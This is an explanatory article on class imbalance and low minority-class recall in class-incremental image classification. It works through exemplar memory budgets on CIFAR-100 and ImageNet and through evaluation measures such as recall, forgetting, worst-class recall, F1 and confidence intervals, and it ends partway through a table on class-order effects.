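# Class imbalance and low recall on minority classes in incremental learning with few stored samples

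## Learning new classes while keeping only a few old samples

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a sample, such as a photograph, to one class on a list. Class-incremental learning trains one classifier in steps, each of which adds new classes. After each step, the classifier has to choose among all the classes learned so far, without being told which step a sample belongs to. A checkout camera that has to recognise new goods every season needs this kind of training.

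When developers add new classes to a network, they usually keep only a few samples of each old class and train on them together with many samples of the new classes. The old classes are then a minority in the training data, and the trained network tends to predict new classes too often and to have low recall on the old ones.

In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) named the setting and set three requirements for a method. It must train on a stream of data in which different classes appear at different times. It must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far at any time. Its memory and computing needs must stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as the number of classes increases. The last requirement rules out the trivial solution of storing all the data and retraining from scratch.

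Much of the research uses CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. An experiment might split the classes into five groups of 20, train the network on the first group, and add one group at each later step. After step five, the network has to sort images into all 100 classes. Papers also call the steps tasks, sessions, phases or contexts.

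### How the network scores an image

The larger part of the network turns an image's pixels into features, a list of numbers that describe the image in ways learned during training. The last layer holds one list of weights for each class. To compute a class's raw score, or logit, it multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

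The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for cow give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For an image x whose true class is y, with z the logits and k running over all the classes in the last layer, it is

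$$L(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that softmax gives the true class. The loss is 0.41 if the image above shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a cow. Training adjusts the weights in both parts of the network in small steps to lower the average loss. Each image pushes the logit of its own class up and the other logits down, and among the wrong classes it pushes hardest on the one with the highest probability.

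At step two of the example, the last layer gains 20 weight vectors, and the sum in the formula runs over 40 classes. Each training image of a new class now lowers the logits of the 20 old classes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the steep drop in a network's performance on earlier classes when it trains on new data without the old. It happens because old and new classes share the same weights, and training changes those weights to fit only the new data.

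Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time, without any measures to prevent forgetting. At the end, it assigned every test image to one of the last ten classes. With 20 classes per step, a network that predicts only the latest classes can classify at most 20% of the test images correctly, since the other 80% belong to earlier classes.

*Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) measures forgetting separately for each class. It takes the test accuracy on a class at the end of the step that introduced it, subtracts the current accuracy, and divides the difference by the original accuracy. A class that falls from 80% to 20% scores 0.75. A completely forgotten class scores 1, and a class that has improved since it was introduced gets a negative score.

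### Why developers discard old images

*Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons not to solve the problem by keeping every image and training on all of them each time. Some devices, with robots as the main example, cannot hold the data. Privacy law may forbid long-term storage of some data, such as patient records. Retraining on everything after each update also takes a lot of computation. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that took a week to train on 32 specialised chips.

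Storage cost is the weakest of these reasons. According to *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), storing one of the largest datasets in the field for a month cost about 2 cents, while training a model on it in steps cost about $100. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using cloud prices. A machine with eight A100 graphics processors cost over $30 an hour, while a terabyte of storage cost less than $25 a month.

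The privacy argument is also flawed. A trained network retains information about its training images, so deleting the images does not by itself protect the people in them, as *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* points out. A hospital that is required to delete its records must still do so. According to *Continual Learning* (2023), both arguments often fail in practice, though some real applications do run with very little memory.

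Reducing computation is a reason to train on fewer images per step, but not to store fewer, because a developer could keep the whole archive on a cheap disk and sample a small part of it at each step. Most experiments in this field still assume a small store, commonly 20 images per class, which is 4% of the CIFAR-100 training set.

### Exemplars and replay

An exemplar is a training sample of an old class that the developer keeps after that class's training step ends. The stored exemplars form the memory, also called a buffer or rehearsal set, and training on them together with new data is called replay, or rehearsal. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form, in which the developer pools the exemplars with the new images and minimises the same cross-entropy loss over the pool. Other developers average the loss separately over the exemplars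 and the new images, then add the two averages with weights, typically one half each. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that replay is impossible where nobody may keep raw samples.

Suppose the memory in the running example holds 2,000 images. At step two, the pool contains 10,000 new images and 2,000 old ones. A random training batch of 128 images (the size Rebuffi and colleagues used) then has about 107 new images and 21 old ones, so each new class appears about five times per batch and each old class about once. By step five, the 21 old images are spread over 80 classes, so each old class appears in roughly one batch in four, while each new class still appears about five times per batch.

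Cho and colleagues tested how much exemplars help by running plain replay on CIFAR-100, in ten steps of ten classes, with different memory sizes. Average accuracy was 26.07% with no exemplars, 48.63% with 20 per class, 71.60% with 200 per class and 77.02% with all 500. The first 20 exemplars per class raised accuracy by more than 22 points, compared with about five points for the last 300. At large memory sizes, however, the network got worse at learning new classes as the memory grew.

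### Two rules for sharing out the memory

The first rule fixes the total number of stored samples and divides it equally among the old classes. Rebuffi and colleagues set the total at 2,000 images for CIFAR-100, so each of t classes gets 2,000/t images, rounded down. At every new step, the developer must discard some exemplars of every old class. The second rule fixes the number per class, say 20, and lets the total grow.

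The table applies both rules to the five-step example. Each ratio compares the 500 training images of a new class with the exemplars of one old class.

| Training step | Old classes | Exemplars per old class, 2,000 in total | Ratio | Exemplars per old class, fixed at 20 | Ratio | Total stored under the per-class rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 5 to 1 | 20 | 25 to 1 | 400 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 10 to 1 | 20 | 25 to 1 | 800 |
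| 4 | 60 | 33 | 15 to 1 | 20 | 25 to 1 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 80 | 25 | 20 to 1 | 20 | 25 to 1 | 1,600 |

After step five both rules leave 20 exemplars for each of the 100 classes, but with a fixed total the old classes start out well represented and lose exemplars at each step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated this changing imbalance as a separate problem in *Rethinking Class-Incremental Learning from a Dynamic Imbalanced Learning Perspective*, since most remedies for unequal class sizes assume that the sizes don't change.

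Masana and colleagues compared a fixed total of 2,000 exemplars with a fixed 20 per class, using plain replay on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes. After the second step, the fixed total was well ahead, with 65.7% accuracy against 49.9%. After the tenth step, the figures were 37.9% and 34.6%. Most of the gap had closed by then, as expected, since the fixed total allows only 22 exemplars per old class during the tenth step. The remaining 3.3 points may come from the better training that the old classes received in the earlier steps.

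Both rules give every old class the same number of exemplars, but the network still forgets some old classes more than others. Tamajo and colleagues found large differences at every step they tested.

### The easier case, where the step is given

In task-incremental learning, the classifier receives the step an image comes from at test time, which can make results look deceptively good. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) illustrates this with a network that learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. If the network receives the step along with the image, it only has to tell cats from dogs or cows from horses. In class-incremental learning it also has to tell cats from cows, and it has never trained on the two together unless some cat images stayed in memory.

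In the CIFAR-100 example the hint cuts the choice from 100 classes to 20. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also gives a smaller example, in which a network learns handwritten digits two at a time and the hint cuts the choice from ten digits to two. When van de Ven and colleagues trained a network on the digits in sequence with no protection against forgetting, it scored 84.32% with the hint and 19.89% without. The second score is almost exactly what a network would get by answering only with the last two digits.

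Another experiment split CIFAR-100 into ten steps of ten classes and used a network whose early layers were pretrained on similar images and then frozen. Replay used 100 exemplars per class.

| Training | Accuracy, step given | Accuracy, step not given |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no exemplars | 61.43% | 7.71% |
| In sequence, with replay | 76.43% | 37.57% |
| All classes at once | 78.78% | 49.78% |

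The bottom row involves no forgetting, yet accuracy still drops by 29 points without the hint because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten. Forgetting and imbalance must account for the rest of the loss in the other rows. Replay came within about two points of training on everything at once with the hint, but fell 12 points short without it.

Methods that store no old samples lose more accuracy when they aren't told which step a test sample's class came from. In tests by Masana and colleagues, Learning without Forgetting, which penalises a network for changing its old outputs while it trains on new classes, reached 76.6% accuracy after ten steps with this information and 30.2% without it. A method's success with this information is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed without it.

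### Reading a confusion matrix

Unlike a single accuracy figure, a confusion matrix shows which classes the network misses. It has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell gives the number of test images with that combination.

In the example, fox is an old class that arrived in step one, and wolf is a new class that arrived in step five. Each has 100 test images. The counts here are invented, and for simplicity the model always answers fox or wolf.

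| True class | Answer: fox | Answer: wolf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (old) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Wolf (new) | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier assigns to that class, and it is calculated from a row. It is 40% for fox (40 out of 100) and 95% for wolf. The per-class test accuracy in the forgetting measure of Tamajo and colleagues is the same quantity. Precision is the share of the samples assigned to a class that truly belong to it, and it is calculated from a column. The network classified 45 samples as fox, 40 of them correctly, so its precision for fox is 89%. It classified 155 as wolf, 95 of them correctly, so its precision for wolf is 61%.

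So the model is usually right when it predicts "fox", but it predicts "fox" too seldom. A developer who checked only the precision of the old class would find nothing wrong. Each fox misclassified as a wolf lowers both the recall of fox and the precision of wolf, so a bias toward new classes typically shows up as low recall on the old class and low precision on the new one.

The network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without any measures to prevent forgetting is the extreme case. It never predicted any of the 90 old classes, so its recall on each was zero and its precision on each was undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

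Masana and colleagues plotted the full confusion matrices for the five-step example, with 20 classes per step. Without exemplars, the network's predictions were concentrated in the last group of classes. With a memory of 2,000 exemplars, the predictions were considerably more spread out, and the network classified 40.9% of the test images correctly after the fifth step. It still predicted the last group's classes too often, largely because the new images far outnumbered the exemplars in training.

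## What makes a class a minority

Researchers in this field call the old classes a minority, but they use the word for three different conditions. A class can be rare in the world, so it seldom appears when the classifier is in use. It can be rare in the current training set because the developer discarded most of its samples. Or the network may have trained on most of its samples long ago and on few recently.

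Suppose a checkout camera learns 20 new products each season from 500 photos each, and the developer keeps 2,000 old photos in total. By season five, each of the 80 old products has 25 photos. The shop sells 10,000 items a day (an invented figure).

| Good | Season learned | Photos in the season-five training set | Sold per day | Minority in what sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saffron | 5 | 500 | 1 | Rare in the world |
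| Bananas | 4 | 25 | 1,000 | Rare in the training set |
| Apples | 1 | 25 | 1,000 | Rare in the training set, not seen recently |
| Truffles | 1 | 25 | 1 | All three |

A class can be a minority in the training set even if it is common in use. For a network that identifies groceries at a checkout, bananas become a minority class when only a few of their photos are stored, although customers buy them all day and the network trained on all 500 banana photos one season ago. Saffron is rarely bought, but it is not a minority in training when it is new, because the network trains on it as often as on any other new product.

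Apples and bananas have the same number of photos and the same sales, so they differ only in when the model trained on them. Ma and Zhu (2026) measure this difference in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning* with a running score for each class. A training sample of the class raises its score, a sample of any other class lowers it, and each contribution shrinks by a fixed factor with every later sample. For example, if the model trains on two samples of class A and then two of class B, the samples might have weights of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, from oldest to newest. Class A's score is then 1/16 + 1/8 − 1/4 − 1/2, or about −0.56, and class B's is about +0.56. Ma and Zhu call this difference temporal imbalance, and they found that the earlier class tends to end up with higher precision and lower recall.

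### Rare in which data

Weiss points out in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* that imbalance is defined only relative to a particular data set or distribution. Developers usually measure it on the training data, because that is the data they have labels for. This works if the classes occur in the same proportions in the training data as in the real world. If a developer has artificially balanced the training set, Weiss still counts the problem as imbalanced, because the rare class is still rare outside it. By the same reasoning, saffron is still a rare purchase and bananas a common one when the training set has 500 photos of saffron and the banana photos have been cut to 25.

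Classes can have similar imbalance ratios for different reasons. Weiss, in *Mining with Rarity*, uses a set of 937 satellite images, of which 41 show oil slicks. That ratio of about 22 to 1 is close to the 20 to 1 that an old CIFAR-100 class faces at step five. No slick images were discarded, so a developer who wants more has to find more slicks, whereas the CIFAR-100 developer had 500 images of every old class and deleted 475 of them. He and Garcia (2009) named these two situations, and *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) repeats their terms. Intrinsic imbalance comes from the problem itself, and extrinsic imbalance comes from outside constraints such as limited time or storage.

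There is no agreed ratio at which a data set becomes imbalanced. Weiss suggests that most practitioners would call an imbalance below 2 to 1 marginal, about 10 to 1 modest and above 1,000 to 1 extreme. Real data sets often have ratios from 10 to 1 to more than 1,000 to 1, according to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026).

Smaller ratios can matter too. Weiss reports that, among 26 two-class data sets, those with ratios between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 had an error rate on the minority class more than ten times that on the majority class. Part of that gap arises because, on test data with the same proportions, a classifier is right more often if it picks the majority class in uncertain cases.

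### The arithmetic of a fixed memory

Let n be the number of training images per new class, K the total number of exemplars and t the number of old classes. Each old class keeps K/t exemplars, so the imbalance ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{n}{K/t} = \frac{nt}{K}$$

For CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars, this ratio is t/4, so it grows by 5 with each step of 20 classes, from 5:1 at step two to 20:1 at step five.

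The ratios are larger on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,280 per class. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) split it into ten steps of 100 classes and kept 20,000 exemplars.

| Training step | Old classes | Exemplars per old class | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 6 to 1 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 13 to 1 |
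| 4 | 300 | 66 | 19 to 1 |
| 6 | 500 | 40 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 900 | 22 | 58 to 1 |

When the total number of stored images is fixed, the ratio gets worse with every step, because t grows while n and K stay the same. To hold CIFAR-100 at 5 to 1, the developer would have to keep 100 images of every old class. That would be 8,000 images by step five, a fifth of all the old data, and the number would keep growing with the number of classes. If the total stays at 2,000, no more classes can be added once each class has a single exemplar, which happens at 2,000 classes and a ratio of 500 to 1. Rebuffi and colleagues accepted this limit, noting that a fixed memory can only support a finite number of classes.

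If each class instead keeps 20 exemplars, the ratio on ImageNet is 64 to 1 from the second step onward. This is worse for the old classes than the fixed total at each of these steps, though the difference is small by the last one.

### A small ratio can hide a small number

Weiss distinguishes relative rarity from absolute rarity. A data set with 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples has the same ratio as one with 10 positive and 1,000 negative, but in the second the learner has only ten positive examples to learn from.

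Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on faces, which shows that old classes can have very different numbers of images at the same imbalance ratio. They used 293,052 photographs of 10,000 people, about 29 per person, added 1,000 people per step and kept 50,000 exemplars. At the last step, the 9,000 old people have five or six stored photos each, so the ratio of new to old images per person is about 5 to 1. CIFAR-100 has the same ratio at step two, but each old class there still has 100 images.

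A developer can remove the imbalance and still have a minority problem. Cutting each new CIFAR-100 class to 25 images at step five would give a ratio of 1 to 1, but the network would then train on only 25 images of each class, old and new, in that step.

The same shortage can create a minority inside a class. Weiss's example is a medical data set in which the class "sick" includes many patients with colds and very few with botulism. Suppose 25 of the 500 apple photos show green apples. If the developer picks 25 exemplars at random, there is a 27% chance that none of them shows a green apple. The imbalance ratio would not reveal this, because the class has 25 exemplars either way.

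### Imbalance between steps and within a step

So far every new class has had the same number of images, but in real data classes usually differ in size. *Gradient Reweighting* (He and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of imbalance that then occur together. Imbalance between steps is the difference in size between the new training data and the exemplars of old classes. Imbalance within a step is the difference in size among classes that arrive together. The paper also uses the second term for unequal numbers of exemplars among the old classes. *A Comparative Study of Calibration Methods for Imbalanced Class Incremental Learning* (Aggarwal, Popescu and colleagues) makes nearly the same distinction, calling the two kinds incremental imbalance and dataset imbalance.

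The imbalance within a step and the imbalance between new and old classes multiply. Suppose a step brings one class with 500 images and another with 50, a ratio of 10 to 1. An old class also started with 50 images, but the developer kept five, so the small new class outnumbers it by 10 to 1. The large new class then outnumbers the old one by 100 to 1.

How the product splits up depends on the memory size. He and Zhu used a version of CIFAR-100 thinned so that the largest class has 500 images and the smallest has five, and allowed 20 exemplars per class in their main experiments. An old class with 500 images drops to 20, while the smallest class keeps all five. The table shows the ratios for three exemplar limits.

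| Exemplars allowed per class | Large new class to large old class | Large old class to smallest old class | Large new class to smallest old class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 20 | 25 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 50 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Storing more images per class narrows the gap between steps but widens the gap among the old classes. The worst ratio stays at 100 to 1 unless the allowance falls below five, when even the smallest class loses images and the ratio rises. This may help explain a result that He and Zhu found odd. When they raised the allowance from 10 to 50 on a similarly thinned set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy generally improved, but only marginally for some methods. They attributed the small gains to the more unequal exemplars.

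Aggarwal and colleagues compared a mildly imbalanced version of ImageNet with a severely imbalanced one, each learned in ten steps of 100 classes. With plain replay and 10,000 exemplars, average accuracy was 45.3% on the mild version and 34.4% on the severe one. Imbalance doesn't explain the whole difference, because the severe version also has far fewer images, with an average of 147 per class compared with 649. The step-by-step results show that unequal class sizes did the most damage in the early steps. Later, when most classes are old, the small memory has the larger effect.

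The size of the imbalance depends on how it is counted. He and Zhu measure the imbalance between steps by totals, comparing all the new images with all the exemplars. In the five-step CIFAR-100 example with 2,000 exemplars, this ratio is 5 to 1 at every step, while the ratio per class climbs from 5 to 1 at step two to 20 to 1 at step five. With 20 exemplars per class, the ratio of totals falls from 25 to 1 at step two to about 6 to 1 at step five, while the ratio per class stays at 25 to 1. The ratio per class better indicates whether the network will mistake an image of an old class, such as apple, for a new class, because it compares one class with another.

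In *One Adapter for All* (2026), "step imbalance" refers to steps that bring different numbers of classes, with the same number of samples for each class. *Dual-Imbalance Continual Learning for Real-World Food Recognition* (2026) combines it with unequal class sizes. Under a fixed memory, step size affects the ratio through t. Adding 50 CIFAR-100 classes in one step raises the ratio at the next step by 12.5, while adding five raises it by 1.25.

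### Why a benchmark minority exists only in training

CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images for every class, which *Dynamic Residual Classifier for Class Incremental Learning* (Chen and Chang, 2023) describes as the standard in this field. Test sets are also balanced in benchmarks whose training data are uneven from the start. He and Zhu thinned out the training classes and left the test sets balanced, and Aggarwal and colleagues did the same, so that every class would have equal importance. On these benchmarks, a minority class is therefore rare in training but as common as any other class in the test.

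At step five of the CIFAR-100 example, the training pool holds 12,000 images. Each new class makes up 4.2% of the pool and each old class 0.21%, while every class makes up 1% of the test set. Old classes are therefore about five times rarer in training than in the test set.

In the shop, a class's share of the training set can be lower or higher than its share of sales. Apples are 10% of sales and truffles 0.01%, but each has 25 of the 12,000 training photos. The training set therefore understates apples by a factor of 48 and overstates truffles by a factor of 21. A test set with equal numbers per class gives both the same weight, so its results don't reflect this difference.

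This matters for any correction that depends on how common each class will be in use. In *A Tale of Two CILs*, He, Wang and Chen adjust the network's scores on the assumption that all classes are equally likely at test time. That is true of CIFAR-100, whose test set has the same number of images for each class. In the shop, the camera would treat truffles and apples as equally likely, although customers buy a thousand apples for every truffle. That would be a poor choice unless missing a truffle costs the shop far more than misreading an apple.

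## Recall, and the averages that hide it

On a test set with equal numbers of images per class, accuracy equals the average recall across classes. Suppose a network has 80% recall on 90 classes and 10% on the other ten. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. A network with 73% recall on every class has the same accuracy, but the first network misses nine out of ten test images in each weak class.

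Reporting accuracy for each training step reveals the weak classes' low recall only if those classes arrived together. If all ten arrived in the first of ten steps, accuracy on that step's classes is 10%, but if one arrived in each step, accuracy is 73% for every step.

### Final and average incremental accuracy

Most papers start from a table of accuracies. Let a_{i,j} be the network's accuracy on test images from the classes of step j after it has trained on steps 1 to i, with all the classes seen so far as possible answers. The accuracy after step i is the average over the steps so far:

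$$A_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{i,j}$$

The final accuracy, A_T, is the average after the last step T. If the steps add different numbers of classes, this average needs weights. A common CIFAR-100 setup starts with 50 classes and adds five in each of ten later steps. With 80% recall on the first 50 classes and 30% on the rest, the unweighted average would be about 35%, although the network would classify 55% of the test images correctly. Masana and colleagues and *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) therefore weight each step by its number of classes.

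Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the accuracies after every step:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_i$$

*Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) uses average incremental accuracy as its primary measure. This average is usually higher than the final accuracy because it includes the early steps, when the network has few classes to choose from and little to forget. With plain replay and 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, Masana and colleagues measured 80.7% accuracy after step one and 37.9% after step ten. The average over the ten steps is about 53%.

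Papers also use "average accuracy" for different figures. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses it for the final accuracy, which other papers call "last accuracy". *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses it for the average over all the steps. For the network above, the first definition gives 37.9% and the second about 53%.

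### What the forgetting measure leaves out

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined forgetting as the best accuracy the network ever had on a step's classes minus its accuracy on them now:

$$f_j^i = \max_{l<i} a_{l,j} - a_{i,j}$$

The average forgetting after step i is the mean forgetting over the i − 1 earlier steps. In one paper's example, accuracy on the first step's classes is 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% after steps one to four, so forgetting is 30 points, the drop from the 80% peak. Some papers instead measure the drop from the accuracy right after the classes were first learned, which gives 20 points. A class with this history would score 0.29 on the per-class scale of Tamajo and colleagues.

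Low forgetting does not imply high recall. A class whose recall was 10% when it was new and is still 10% has zero forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added a second measure, intransigence, for a network's failure to learn new classes. It is the accuracy of a reference network trained on all the data so far minus the accuracy of the incremental network, both measured on the newest classes. Zhou and colleagues found that training with no protection against forgetting gave the lowest intransigence, because penalties that protect old classes make new ones harder to learn.

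Measured forgetting also rises because each step adds classes to choose from, even if the network has lost nothing it learned. Masana and colleagues left forgetting out of their main comparison for this reason.

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, proposed a measure of forgetting that keeps the difficulty constant. Cumulative forgetting tests the network on the classes of the first k steps and allows only those classes as answers, even after the network has learned others. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps with 20 exemplars per class, average forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by the cumulative one. With two exemplars per class, the figures were 81.6 and 4.0. They concluded that forgetting is not the main cause of the falling accuracy.

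Cumulative forgetting measures whether the network can still tell old classes from one another, but it leaves out all classes from later steps. If a fox image gets its highest logit for wolf and its second highest for fox, it still counts as correct as long as wolf belongs to a later step. Cumulative forgetting can therefore be near zero while recall on old classes is low. In the same experiment, final accuracy was 40.6% with 20 exemplars per class and 66.8% with all the old data.

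Both versions are usually averaged over the classes in a step, which hides differences in how much the network forgets each class. They also depend on when the developer tests. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested networks after every training update and found sharp temporary drops on old classes at the start of a new step, which tests at the end of each step had missed. These drops matter for a checkout camera that keeps working while it trains, but not if the developer installs the new network only after training.

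### The worst class

The lowest recall of any class shows directly how weak the worst class is. Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, recommend this measure for factories, where a high average can hide a type of defect that the network rarely detects. They compared three methods on CIFAR-100, with the classes learned in ten steps. GDumb trains a network only on the stored samples. DER adds new features at each step and freezes the old ones. Weight Align corrects the last layer's bias toward new classes.

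| Method | Mean accuracy, 20 exemplars per class | Worst-class score | Mean accuracy, 2 exemplars per class | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 32.7% | 6.5% | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| DER | 66.8% | 6.3% | 38.3% | 2.1% |
| Weight Align | 60.7% | 6.9% | 39.4% | 2.5% |

With 20 exemplars per class, DER has twice the mean accuracy of GDumb and a slightly lower worst-class score.

The score in the table can rank a worse method higher, though. It averages the worst-class recall over the steps and multiplies the result by one minus the gap between the highest and lowest values. If a method's worst-class recall is 90%, 10% and 10% after three steps, it scores 0.2 × 36.7%, or 7.3%. A method with 50%, 10% and 10% scores 0.6 × 23.3%, or 14%, although its recall is much lower after the first step and the same after the other two. The worst-class recall after each step, without averaging or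 scaling, doesn't have this problem. By that measure, too, Konaté and colleagues found that DER and Weight Align came close to GDumb as the number of steps grew.

The minimum is also sensitive to chance. If each of 100 classes had a true recall of 73% and 100 test images, the measured recalls would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and the lowest would be about 62% on average. A worst-class recall of 62% is therefore no evidence of a weak class in this case, but one of 10% clearly is.

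### Geometric mean and F1

The geometric mean multiplies the recalls of all C classes and takes the C-th root:

$$G = \left(\prod_{c=1}^{C} R_c\right)^{1/C}$$

If 90 classes have 80% recall and ten have 10%, the geometric mean of the recalls is 65%, compared with an ordinary mean of 73%. A single class with zero recall makes the geometric mean zero. That is useful with two classes, but with 100 classes a network that misses one class entirely gets the same score as a network that misses 50.

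Neither measure counts false alarms. The F1 score combines a class's precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high. In the fox and wolf network described earlier, fox has 89% precision and 40% recall, for an F1 of 55%, and wolf has an F1 of 75%. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean over the classes, here 65%, so each class counts equally regardless of how many test samples it has. Because it is an average, it can still be high when one class is weak, if enough other classes are strong.

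### One positive sample in a thousand

Accuracy is most misleading when the test data are imbalanced too. In a stream of 100,000 samples with 100 positives, such as fraudulent payments, a classifier that never predicts the positive class is right 99.9% of the time. A useful detector might find 70 of the 100 positives and raise false alarms on 1% of the negatives (999 samples), which gives it a lower accuracy of about 99.0%.

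| Measure | Never predicts positive | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall on positives | 0% | 70% |
| Precision on positives | Undefined | 6.5% |
| F1 on positives | 0% | 12% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 50% | 56% |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 0% | 83% |

The useless classifier has the highest accuracy. The geometric mean correctly ranks the detector higher, but gives it a score of 83% even though about 14 of every 15 of its alarms are false. Whether 70 detections justify 999 false alarms depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

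Precision and F1 change with the share of positives in the test data, but recall does not. On a balanced test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, the same detector would raise 70 correct alarms and one false alarm, for an F1 of 82%. A developer who tested it on that set and then installed it on the stream would see F1 fall to 12%.

*A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano, 2022) notes that most training procedures treat every sample as equally important, so classifiers become more biased toward the majority class as its share of the data grows. Accuracy also weights every sample equally, so it rewards this bias.

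### Area under the precision-recall curve

A detector usually gives each sample a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold finds more positives and usually adds false alarms. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A common way to compute the area under the curve is to rank the samples by score, take the precision at each positive's rank, and average these values. If three positives rank first, third and tenth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the area is about 66%.

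A random ranking gives an area under the precision-recall curve about equal to the share of positives, which is 0.1% on the stream and 50% on a balanced test set. An area of 20% would be much better than chance on the stream but worse than chance on the balanced set, so the area is hard to interpret without knowing the share of positives.

The area depends only on the ranking, so it can be high while the classifier's decisions are poor. Suppose training on new classes lowers the fox logit by the same amount b for every image and leaves the other logits unchanged. If p is the probability of fox, the odds p/(1 − p) are multiplied by e^(−b) for every image. The images keep their order, so the area for fox stays the same, but its recall falls. High area with low recall therefore suggests a bias that the developer could correct by raising that class's logit by a constant. If the area is low, no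 constant shift can give the class both high recall and high precision.

Classes with zero recall can also differ in how close they are to being recognised. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, give the example of two networks that both misclassify an image. One gives the true class a probability of 48% and a wrong class 49%, while the other gives the true class 5% and a wrong class 70%. They trained a network with plain replay on CIFAR-100 and found 31 cases in which a class had no correct predictions. In these cases, the true class typically ranked between about 25th and 41st of the 100 classes and had a probability of 1% or less, so near misses seem to have been uncommon.

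### How uncertain recall is on a rare class

If a test contains 20 positives and the detector finds 14, the measured recall is 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the test cannot distinguish a detector that misses half the positives from one that misses a sixth. The calculation here uses Wilson's formula, with R the measured recall, n the number of positives and z = 1.96:

$$\frac{R + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

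The last column shows how many samples somebody would have to label to find that many positives in a stream where one in a thousand is positive.

| Positives found | Recall | 95% interval | Samples to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% | 20,000 |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | 20,000 |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | 100,000 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% | 1,000,000 |

The third row also applies to a single CIFAR-100 class, which has 100 test images. A five-point difference in one class's recall between two methods could easily be chance. The intervals assume that the test samples are independent, but 20 photos of the same fox provide much less information than photos of 20 different foxes.

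Collecting enough test samples may be harder in practice than in benchmarks. Konaté and colleagues point out that a developer who can't keep old training data may not be able to keep old test data either. The network also can't train on old samples that are reserved for testing.

### The order in which classes arrive

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of test samples. Retraining the network with the classes in a different order can change the results much more.

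*The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much class order affects accuracy by training each method on every possible way to split six classes into three ordered steps of two, which gives 6!/(2!)³ = 90 orders. For Hide-Prompt, a method that starts from a pretrained network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 classes differed by almost 20 points between the hardest order and the easiest. For other methods, the gap ranged from under one point to 39.

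The table compares the lowest and highest final accuracy over all 90 orders with the range from three random orders, the usual practice. The last column gives the range from the three orders that Lai and colleagues propose. All rows use CIFAR-100 classes except the last, which uses ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects.

| Method | Starts from | All 90 orders | Three random orders | Proposed three orders |
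|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | Pretrained network | 98.5% to 98.8% | 98.7% to 98.8% | 98.7% to 98.8% |
| Hide-Prompt | Pretrained network | 72.5% to 91.2% | 79.7% to 90.7% | 73.0% to 90.8% |
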